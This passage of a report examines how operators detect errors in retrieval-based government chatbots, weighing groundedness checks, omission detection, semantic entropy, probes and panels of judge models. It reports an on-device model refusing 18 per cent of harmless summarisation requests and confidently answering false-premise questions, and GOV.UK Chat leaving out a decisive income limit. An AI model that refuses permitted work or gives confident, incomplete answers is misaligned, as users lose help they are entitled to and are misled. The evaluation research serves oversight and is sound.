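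The third step depends on which verdicts the judge can give. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing workplace question-answering systems, includes the full instructions for its judge. The judge can label a claim "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported", but not "contradicted", and a claim counts as unsupported only if no passage supports it. An answer that gives an old fee can therefore pass if one page still lists that fee, even when another page lists the new one.

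WinSyn's score is the number of supported claims plus half the partially supported ones, divided by the total. An answer with nine supported claims and one invented deadline scores 0.9, although the deadline may be the only part the user acts on. Chen and colleagues instead fail the whole answer if any sentence is unsupported. This suits public guidance better, but it produces more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 11 per cent of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 69 per cent of answers that contain ten claims, all of them supported.

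### Entailment models and model judges

An entailment model is usually a small model trained on pairs of texts to predict whether one follows from the other. *GSAR* (2026) describes two common tools. Vectara's HHEM is a classifier that compares an answer with its source and labels the answer as hallucinated or not. RAGAS, an open-source library, uses a judge model to split the answer into statements, then calculates the share that the retrieved text supports. A classifier costs less to run on every answer. A judge model can explain its verdict, but it has the same biases here as in other grading tasks.

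The form of a detector's output affects how much work a reviewer must do to check a flag. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares detectors that give one score for a whole answer, detectors that highlight suspicious words, and its own method, which also links each claim to the relevant passage. A reviewer who has only a score must repeat the whole search.

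### How well the detectors do

The main public benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combines 11 datasets of claims that people have marked as supported or unsupported by a document. Its test set has 29,320 claims. The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a detector accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

In November 2026 Hobbs and Hinson's GauntletScore, a commercial system that combines three models, scored 79.51 per cent. The best single model on the leaderboard, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.45, and the gap is too small to show which is better. GauntletScore reached about 91 per cent on its best dataset but only 60 on ExpertQA, which contains questions from specialists in many fields. The other leading systems also scored about 60 on ExpertQA, so the low scores probably result from the material or its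 labels rather than from any one detector.

Two of GauntletScore's three models, used alone, each accepted about 89 per cent of supported claims and caught about 67 per cent of unsupported ones. Suppose an application makes 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported. Either model would catch about 34 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 105 of the other 950, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right. When both models were highly confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7 per cent of the time, but such claims made up only a fifth of the total. An operator could use this agreement to decide which claims need no further check.

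Chen and colleagues at Amazon built TRIVIA+, a harder test for retrieval-augmented generation. It has 3,224 answers by three models, with source texts of up to 94,000 characters. Trained annotators labelled every sentence, and some sentences received six labels because a single annotator was right only about 77 per cent of the time. The best detector was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt. It caught 82 per cent of the unfaithful answers, and 60 per cent of its flags were right, for an F1 of 0.69.

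Every detector did worse when the source was long. The Claude judge's F1 fell from 0.71 on texts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000, and a detector trained for the task fell from 0.73 to 0.50. The detectors and the models that wrote the answers date from 2024 or earlier, so current judges may well do better.

Operators who test a detector on errors they planted themselves may overestimate how well it catches natural ones. In the same study, the trained detector had an F1 of 0.996 on a dataset in which a model had been told to hallucinate, but between 0.66 and 0.67 on errors that models had made naturally.

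### Checking citations and links

A link check tests only whether a cited page exists and opens, and a relevance check tests whether it covers the same subject as the claim. A page can pass both without supporting the claim.

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues ran all three checks on reports that 14 models wrote after searching the web. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims attached to them. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 make 150 searches and other tool calls instead of two, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent, while the links remained sound. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80 to 58 per cent.

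These figures may overstate the problem. The researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and counted uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises another benchmark, in which citation accuracy was between 78 and 94 per cent. GOV.UK Chat also has an easier task, since it answers short questions using one website. The Government Digital Service reports that its instructions make the model cite the pages it uses and avoid invented links. A user can therefore expect a working link to a relevant page, but still has to read the page to check whether it supports the answer.

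### The Tax-Free Childcare answer

In May 2026 The Times reported an exchange that shows a groundedness check may have little information to use. According to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, a user asked GOV.UK Chat what would happen to their eligibility for Tax-Free Childcare if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. It reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level.

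A parent loses eligibility for the scheme if their expected adjusted net income is over £100,000. Adjusted net income is taxable income from all sources, minus certain deductions such as some pension contributions. The limit applies to each parent, according to HMRC's *826,000 families boost finances with childcare savings*, so a partner's income can also end the entitlement.

The rise takes the user to exactly £100,000, which is not over the limit. The conclusion is right if that is their whole adjusted net income and their partner is also within the limit, but £500 in bank interest would make it wrong if the user had no deductions. The user may also have paid enough into a pension to be well below the limit, but the tool didn't prompt them for this information.

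Suppose the application had retrieved the page with the limit. A groundedness check would probably treat the parts of the exchange like this:

| Part of the exchange | Is it right? | Likely result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| "You would remain eligible" | Only if both parents are within the limit | Pass, or "partially supported" from a strict judge |
| "No upper limit", meaning that the scheme has none | No | Flag, because the page contradicts it |
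| "No upper limit affects you", meaning that your income is within it | Only if both parents are within the limit | Probably pass |
| The £100,000 limit, left out | A serious omission | No flag, because there is no claim to check |
| A question about other income, never asked | A serious omission | No flag, for the same reason |

The result for the central claim depends on a few words. If the answer had been only "Yes, you would remain eligible", there would have been even less to flag.

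The application might instead have retrieved passages that didn't mention the limit, and the model could then have taken the omission as evidence that there was no limit. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes an example of this mistake. A model was asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, so the model answered that the company had raised nothing. A careful check would flag both answers, because a passage that doesn't address a claim doesn't support it.

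The tax expert Dan Neidle told The Times that the tool's answers to tax questions were misleading and gave the impression of advice, particularly on childcare. DSIT disputed this and said the responses were appropriate, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*. The department can defend the conclusion about a rise of exactly £1,000, but leaving out the limit is harder to defend. Someone on £99,000 who doesn't know where the limit is might accept a rise of £1,500 and lose the support.

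Which? found a similar problem at another boundary. It asked whether a person starts paying tax when they earn £12,570 a year, and the tool answered no. That is correct, because tax starts just above that figure, but it could mislead someone trying to find out when deductions begin. GOV.UK Chat gave a fuller answer when LITRG asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return. It gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income, explained that other factors could require a return and encouraged the user to check them.

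### When the source itself is the problem

A groundedness check compares an answer with the passages that the search returned, so it misses the search's mistakes, such as fetching the rule for England when the user is in Scotland.

Retrieving the right passage would prevent some of these errors. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) took 1,248 wrong answers that a model had given without some of the necessary paragraphs, and supplied the missing text. The model then answered 27 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 1 per cent when it was asked again with the old evidence. Scoring by exact match with the reference answer probably understates the gain, but many errors seem to persist even when the model has the right text.

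Outdated pages are harder to deal with, because the check uses the same faulty text as the answer. GDS's search favours current documents, which reduces the risk, but an old figure can remain on a page that a department has updated for another reason. When two current pages conflict, a check can reveal the conflict only if it compares the claim with both. Someone then has to decide which page is right, because a groundedness detector can't do that from the text alone.

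### Errors of omission

*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) tested models on data from 157 races, for which the full set of relevant facts was available, to measure how much well-supported answers leave out. Grok-4.3 was the most precise leading model, with 89 per cent of its claims supported by the sources, but its answers covered only 46 per cent of the relevant facts. It came last when the score took both into account. A monitor that measures only groundedness therefore rewards short answers.

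In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts reviewed answers drawn from research papers, and all ten identified some kind of incomplete answer without prompting. The Which? question about rent suggests that an answer can be incomplete even when the tool has the relevant guidance. GOV.UK Chat's answer left out the new Making Tax Digital rules, which require some landlords to keep digital records and report more often. When the writer asked about those rules directly, the tool gave their thresholds and dates in detail.

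In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured whether model judges can find omissions. They built 500 pairs of medical consultation notes, which a judge can compare with a transcript much as it compares an answer with a web page. Each pair had a sound version and a flawed one. The flawed note left out a fact in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered statement in the rest.

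The researchers tried eight ways of prompting a judge. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges ranked the flawed note below the sound one in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, the range was 50 to 63 per cent; guessing would give 50 per cent.

The task is harder still for an operator, who has only one version of an answer. Judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness and completeness flagged 40 to 42 per cent of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32 per cent of the sound ones. Changing the wording or asking eight times didn't solve the problem. These judges answered without reasoning first, to keep costs realistic. One prompt did better with a Gemini judge that could reason, catching about 20 per cent of omissions with fewer than 4 per cent false alarms.

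Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the question. Asking "Is this claim in the transcript?" gives a judge a specific claim to look for, which "Is anything missing?" does not. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same pattern when open models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. The models caught 71 to 86 per cent of wrong entries but only 10 to 38 per cent of missing ones. The largest model found the most missing entries, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions to each list that was already complete.

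### Partial remedies

#### Completeness checks

A completeness check lets a judge look for omissions. A model first lists the facts that the answer should contain, using only the question and the source, and then checks the answer for each one. For the childcare question, the list would include the £100,000 limit and the fact that it applies to adjusted net income. The check would flag an answer that left out either one.

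Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this method. A pipeline that checked each fact separately caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of sound notes. A single long prompt caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent, at roughly a tenth of the cost per note. Both are clear improvements, but even the single prompt missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions.

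Someone also has to decide which facts matter, or the check will require answers to include every condition on the page. Two models that graded the importance of medical details agreed only slightly (kappa 0.18). A different pair, using a written grading scale, reached 0.66. GDS could write a similar scale for guidance pages that ranks limits and exclusions highest.

Some systems define "completeness" much more narrowly. *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (2026) uses the term to describe a check for refusals and answers in the wrong format, so a number from the wrong financial year can score 100 per cent.

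#### Clarifying questions

GOV.UK Chat's router can ask a clarifying question, but the childcare question doesn't look ambiguous, because it contains two exact figures. The missing information becomes apparent only after the router has run, when the application finds the rule about adjusted net income. A second check after the search could compare the conditions in the guidance with what the user has provided and ask, "Does that figure include all your taxable income?" Extra questions lengthen the exchange, so they make most sense when the missing fact could reverse the answer. If the user can't supply that fact, the tool can give the rule with its condition or refer them to an adviser.

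#### Quoting the source

An application can show the exact sentence behind each important claim and link to the page it came from. Ordinary software can confirm that the quotation appears in the source, so this step needs no model judge, and a user can read one sentence faster than a page. If the childcare answer had quoted the income condition, the user would have seen the limit. But the model has to choose the right sentence, and an exact quotation from an outdated page is still wrong.

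#### Fixed rules for thresholds and prices

Ordinary software is best suited to checking figures such as fees, rates and limits. Staff keep a table of current values and the dates they apply, and the application either inserts the value or compares it with the model's answer. The Department for Business and Trade's post, quoted by Broome, describes a Google AI overview that gave the cost of setting up a charity as £40 by post and £13 online. The department contrasted this with the company registration fees of £124 and £100. A rule linked to the official table would have caught any answer that gave £13 as the current online fee for registering a company.

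A rule that only compares figures would have missed the childcare error, because the reported answer didn't state a limit. To catch it, the rule would have to require every answer about income and Tax-Free Childcare to include the limit. It would also have to record the boundary correctly, since parents become ineligible only when their income exceeds £100,000.

GDS has ruled out ad hoc fixes for particular questions, because the tool covers hundreds of thousands of pages and every improvement has to work across them. A maintained table of values would be more general than such fixes, and it could start with the subjects people ask about most. Think Digital Partners reports that these are tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

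## Detecting errors from uncertainty and disagreement

Several methods can check live answers for errors without the source documents that a groundedness check needs or the correct answers that expert marking needs. They rely on signs that a model is uncertain, such as low probabilities for the words it chose or different answers when the same question is repeated. They work only if wrong answers show more of these signs than right ones, so confident errors are the hardest to detect this way.

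### The signals and their costs

| Signal | What the operator measures | Extra cost per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The average probability of the text fragments (tokens) in the answer | Almost none | Output probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A percentage that the model writes beside its answer | A few words | None beyond ordinary use |
| Self-assessment | The probability of "true" when the model marks its own answer | One short call | Output probabilities |
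| Repeated sampling | The share of repeated answers that agree | Often 5 to 10 more answers | None beyond ordinary use |
| Semantic entropy | The spread of meanings among repeated answers | The same, plus comparisons between answers | A model that compares meanings |
| Probe | An error score from a small classifier | Almost none, after training | Internal numbers and labelled answers |
| Second model | Whether another model agrees with the answer | At least one call | Another model |

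A language model computes the probability of each token as it writes an answer. Researchers usually average the logarithms of these probabilities so that a long answer doesn't look suspicious just because it contains more tokens.

In self-assessment, which researchers call P(True), the operator shows the model the question and its answer in a separate step, offers the options "A. True" and "B. False", and reads the probability of "A". The assessment relies on the same knowledge as the answer, so a misconception can affect both.

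Repeated sampling relies on the randomness in a model's choice of words. The operator can request all the samples at once, so five answers don't take five times as long as one, but the operator pays for each. Probes such as SingProbe cost far less to run, but someone has to label answers as right or wrong to train them.

### How semantic entropy works

Repeated answers rarely match word for word, even when they mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. The method has three steps:

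1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Compare the answers and put two in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Work out each group's share of the answers and put the shares into the entropy formula.

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, and ln is the natural logarithm, which gives a result in units called nats. If the ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the calculation is:

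−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

When the model's output probabilities are available, the standard version weights the answers by them instead of simply counting. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly. Counting gives these results for ten answers:

| Ten answers to the same question | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All have the same meaning and are right | 0 |
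| All have the same meaning and are wrong | 0 |
| Groups of 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 |

Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answers are true. Ten identical wrong answers therefore score the same as ten identical right ones.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of tasks and models, compared with 0.70 for self-assessment and 0.69 for entropy based on wording alone, so grouping answers by meaning made a substantial difference. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They say it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because its training text repeated a common misconception.

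The result also depends on how the grouping handles detail. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. The same sensitivity could help find omissions. If some of GOV.UK Chat's answers about Tax-Free Childcare mentioned the £100,000 limit and others didn't, they would probably fall into separate groups and raise the entropy, but if all ten answers left it out, the entropy could be 0.

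Long answers take more work to check because they contain many claims, and two good answers may cover different ones. In one study of biographies written by GPT-4, researchers had a model split each text into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then collected three new answers to each question. An answer with ten claims and two questions per claim would need 60 more answers, which is too many to generate for every question a busy public service receives.

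### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same error and how well detectors find it. They compared the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next token with 15 more answers drawn with some randomness. When the first answer was wrong, they classed the error as self-consistent if all 15 samples matched its meaning and inconsistent if at least one differed.

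The questions covered general knowledge and science. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each of four models on each subject. One contained only inconsistent errors and the other only self-consistent ones, with equal numbers of wrong answers and equal numbers of right ones. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two subjects:

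| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-assessment | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other subject | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same subject | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and usually the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. This result is almost inevitable, because self-consistent errors are by definition wrong answers that the model repeats when sampled again. Suppose that none of the wrong answers vary and 10 per cent of the right ones do. Each wrong answer then ties with 90 per cent of the right answers and has lower entropy than the other 10 per cent. Since a tie counts as half, the AUROC is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which is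 worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The results for the other detectors are more informative because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't determine them. Token probability performed close to chance on many of these errors. Probes did much better, so a model's internal state can contain evidence of an error that its repeated answers don't show. Okutomi's test found no difference between confident right answers and confident wrong ones, but it measured only how far the internal state moved after a disturbance, and a trained probe can use other patterns.

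A probe did less well when the researchers trained it on one subject and tested it on another. An operator such as GDS would therefore probably need labelled answers about its own subjects, and would have to keep checking the probe as those subjects changed.

A detector's overall performance depends on the mix of errors the model makes. A detector might have an AUROC of 0.90 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones. If a small model makes 80 inconsistent errors and 20 self-consistent ones, the overall AUROC is (0.8 × 0.90) + (0.2 × 0.45) = 0.81. If a better model makes 20 of each, the overall AUROC falls to about 0.68, so the detector is worse at finding the better model's errors even though there are 60 fewer of them.

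### Agreement in newer models

The models in that study date from 2024. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides a partial test on newer ones. In a graduate computing course, 53 participants asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family hard questions, repeating each question 50 times. Some came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Ding later ran a smaller test on Anthropic's Claude models, using 48 of these questions and collecting ten answers to each.

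The table compares each model's overall error rate, based on its most common answer to each question, with its error rate when at least 80 per cent of its answers agreed:

| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when at least 80% agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |

Agreement between a model's answers to the same question was useful for detecting errors by Sonnet but of very little use for GPT-4.1. In each family, the larger model's answers agreed more often than the mid-sized model's but were no more accurate. GPT-4.1 reached 80 per cent agreement on 77 per cent of the questions, and Opus did so on 88 per cent.

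These aren't typical error rates for a public service, because the questions were very difficult and a few may have had wrong answer keys. The 80 per cent threshold is also looser than Tan and colleagues' definition. Some of the agreement came from the multiple-choice format, because GPT-4.1 was partly choosing answers by their position in the list. When Ding reordered the options on 48 questions, the model's most common answer had the same content as before on only 56 per cent of them.

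On 50 of the questions, the correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for self-assessment, but the margins of error were too wide to rank the three signals. Agreement was more useful for saving money. In a simulation that stopped sampling once the answers had settled, the average number of samples fell from 50 to about 20 with no increase in errors.

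Rewording a question can reveal unstable answers that repeating the same question misses. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 older open models with varied prompts, for example by paraphrasing the text or reordering the options. On medical exam questions, most of the largest models changed at least half of their answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, most of the wrong answers stayed the same. The share of errors that repeated sampling can catch therefore depends on the subject as well as the model.

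Ganesh and colleagues also tested four detection scores on three sets of questions. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, but between right and wrong answers in only six, none of them on TruthfulQA. The researchers conclude that such methods detect consistency rather than correctness. That is a little too strong, since half the combinations did show a difference between right and wrong answers, but it fits the questions on which models repeat a popular falsehood.

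Retrieving documents reduced errors overall and also turned some stable errors into unstable ones, because differently worded questions brought back different documents. It would therefore make sense for the operator of a tool like GOV.UK Chat to reword the question and repeat the search as well as the answer. Rerunning only the model on the same outdated page will probably produce the same outdated figure every time.

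### An audit of Apple's on-device model

Repeated sampling did much better in a study of a small model in commercial use. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (*Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, 2026) audited the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple builds into its devices and opens to outside developers. The model's answers typically reach users without any checks on a server.

The researchers asked the model 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about a property of something that doesn't exist. It should have declined to answer or corrected the premise, but it answered 69 per cent of them with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. It also refused to summarise 18 per cent of 310 harmless texts, while three open models of similar size refused none. Apple's more permissive setting made no real difference to the refusals. Changing the model's overall level of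 caution would be unlikely to fix both faults, because more caution would add refusals and less would add invented answers.

On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 per cent, and its AUROC for separating correct from wrong answers was 0.47 (0.5 is chance). The wording of the answers was also a poor guide to errors. The researchers recorded 15 features visible to a reader, such as length, readability and hedging words, in 3,019 confident answers, of which 2,161 were wrong. A classifier using all 15 had an AUROC of only 0.55.

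This casts doubt on the belief of some people in GDS's user research that they would notice a wrong answer. However, the audit did not test human readers, and someone who knows the subject can judge an answer by that knowledge as well as by its wording.

Pandey and colleagues then compared several signals on general-knowledge questions and school maths problems:

| Signal | AUROC, general knowledge | AUROC, maths |
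|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedging in the written reasoning | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Length of the response | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Only agreement worked reasonably well on both. The researchers used it for an abstention rule: the application gives no answer if the five samples disagree too much. On 76 false-premise questions, the number of confident invented answers fell from 57 (75 per cent) to two (2.6 per cent).

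This test couldn't show what the rule costs, because abstaining was the right response to every question. The results on 103 ordinary factual questions show the cost:

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 44 | 24 |
| Confident wrong answers | 59 | 5 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 74 |

The rule removed 54 of the 59 errors, but it also removed 20 of the 44 right answers and left 72 per cent of the questions unanswered, which few public services could accept. An operator could still use disagreement to choose answers for staff to review, or apply the rule only to questions where a mistake would be serious.

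#### How this fits with the work on self-consistent errors

The audit and the study by Tan and colleagues seem to disagree about repeated sampling because they tested different mixtures of errors. Tan and colleagues isolated the errors that never varied, while Pandey and colleagues tested all the errors of a small model, and small models make many that vary. False premises are particularly likely to produce varying answers. If something doesn't exist, the model has no fact about it to recall and may invent a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday.

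The five wrong answers that passed the abstention rule made up 17 per cent of the answers the application still gave. They are close to what Tan and colleagues call self-consistent errors, although agreement among five samples is a weaker test than agreement among 15. A user who knew about the rule might trust these wrong answers more because they had passed it.

The audit covers one model from one company, and the researchers did not record the software version. The abstention tests were small and used a single threshold. The model also got more than half of the factual questions wrong, so there were plenty of unstable errors to catch. GOV.UK Chat is far more accurate, and a larger share of its errors may be stable. The audit does not show how many of its errors the same rule would catch.

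Agreement isn't always the best signal, even among small models. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) compared six detectors on 600 responses from four open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Self-assessment had an AUROC of 0.69, while agreement among five answers had 0.64. Semantic entropy tended to score correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. The agreement measure may have been too crude, because it counted the claims that answers shared and could miss a claim that was worded differently. Operators should check that high scores go with errors before relying on any of these signals.

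### Asking a second model

A second model can expose an error that the first model makes repeatedly, if the second model doesn't make the same error. It can answer the question independently, grade the first model's answer, or supply its internal activations to a probe.

Tan and colleagues tried the probe. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer once, without writing anything, and a classifier turns its internal numbers into an error score. The researchers combined this with the score from the first model's own probe:

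combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score

The weight λ was chosen using separate questions. The combination raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.79 and 0.88 with probes trained on the other subject, and to between 0.81 and 0.93 with probes trained on the same subject. Reading an answer once also takes much less compute than generating ten more.

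The benefit of adding a second model depended on which model was added. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to science questions, the first model's probe alone had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised this by only 0.01 or 0.02. Adding Llama 3.1-70B raised it to 0.88, with 85 per cent of the weight on the larger model. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting put 100 per cent on the larger model, so the first model's probe added nothing.

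Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a more capable model read the answer. This could help operators of closed models, who can run an open second model and train a probe on its internal numbers. But Tan and colleagues tested short factual answers, and an open model may be less capable than the closed model it is checking.

#### How often two models make the same mistake

Tan and colleagues chose a second model because they had found little overlap between models' repeated errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

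The results were less encouraging in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared far more models, 71 in all, on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent for random choice.

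The two studies can both be right because they use different denominators. Suppose the first model makes 100 repeated errors, and the second model answers 80 of those questions correctly and gives the same wrong answer as the first to 12 of the other 20. Kim and colleagues would report 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent, while Tan and colleagues would report 12 out of 100, or 12 per cent. Tan and colleagues also required the second model to repeat the error in every sample, which lowers their figure further.

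The share of all the first model's errors that the second model repeats matters more to an operator, because the second model would fail to expose those errors. A strong second model keeps this share low by getting more answers right. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models have more of their errors in common, even when they come from different companies. When one model grades another, it marks a shared mistake as correct, so judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

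In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in 130 models. They grouped the models by accuracy and found that models from different developers made more similar mistakes in the more accurate groups. Their similarity measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance, as Cohen's kappa does, and accounts for the probabilities that models give to each option.

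Goel and colleagues also found that judges without an answer key favoured models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1-70B. Yet Llama answered 51 per cent of the multiple-choice versions of the questions correctly, against 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

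Newer models also share confident errors. In Ding's small test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Both models tended to repeat these answers across samples, so neither semantic entropy nor a comparison between the two would have given much sign of an error.

#### Accuracy matters more than a different family

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out what shared mistakes cost. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of false claims that two models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share that both accept is:

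p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models check the same 1,000 false claims and each accepts 10 per cent of them. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 10 claims, and the second model would expose 90 of the first model's 100 errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, both would accept 0.01 + (0.3 × 0.09) = 3.7 per cent, or 37 claims. The second model would then expose 63 of the first model's errors and appear to confirm the other 37.

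People often recommend checking a model with a second model from a different family, such as using a GPT model to check Claude. In tests of 15 open models, using a different family lowered the correlation between the errors of one type of probe from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. A different family may therefore help a little, but the second model's accuracy usually matters more.

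The formula supports this. If the second model in the example accepted 5 per cent of false claims instead of 10, with the correlation still at 0.3, both models would accept about 2.5 per cent of false claims. If the second model still accepted 10 per cent but the correlation fell to 0.2, both would accept 2.8 per cent.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose finding some shared errors without ground truth by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "a parent with an adjusted net income of £101,000 is eligible" and "a parent with an adjusted net income of £101,000 is not eligible". Exactly one of the two statements is true, so if both models accept both, they must share an error. The rate of such cases is a minimum for the rate of shared errors.

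After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this test revealed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in written verdicts, depending on the dataset. It missed every case in which both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. These are the most consistent errors, and an outside observer cannot distinguish them from two correct verdicts.

#### Larger panels

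Adding more models brings diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, which is also the central question in a groundedness check. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9/(1 + (8 × 0.391)) = 2.2

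With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The test used sentences on which people often disagree, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings. But by the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

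The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often every model in a panel gets the same question wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2 per cent). A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that they would all fail on only about 2.1 per cent. No method that chooses among the models' answers can get those 17 right.

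Legal questions are closer to the work of a government assistant. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, because the vote included weaker models that shared one another's mistakes.

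At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The best model was wrong on 9.5 per cent, so at least one other model had the right answer for about five in six of its errors. An operator could send questions to a person when the models disagree, but would also get many false alarms, because at least one of the other 14 models will often be wrong when the best model is right.

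## Interaction logs, user feedback and improvement

When two models disagree about an answer, or an expert marks it wrong, the operator still has to find out why the application produced it. The main evidence is the interaction log, which also records how users reacted and can be used to improve the next version.

### What a useful log entry holds

Suppose someone asks GOV.UK Chat what it costs to register a company online, and it answers £50 instead of £100. An entry with only the question and the answer would reveal the mistake to anyone who knew the fee, but not its cause. A fuller entry might hold the following:

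| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Message | The question, with any earlier turns of the conversation |
| Instructions | The system prompt and its version number |
| Router and filter verdicts | A genuine question, passed by both filters |
| Retrieved documents | Identifiers of three chunks, with their text and relevance scores |
| Tool calls (requests to other programs, such as a calculator) | None |
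| Model | The exact version that replied, and its settings |
| Answer | "It costs £50", with a link |
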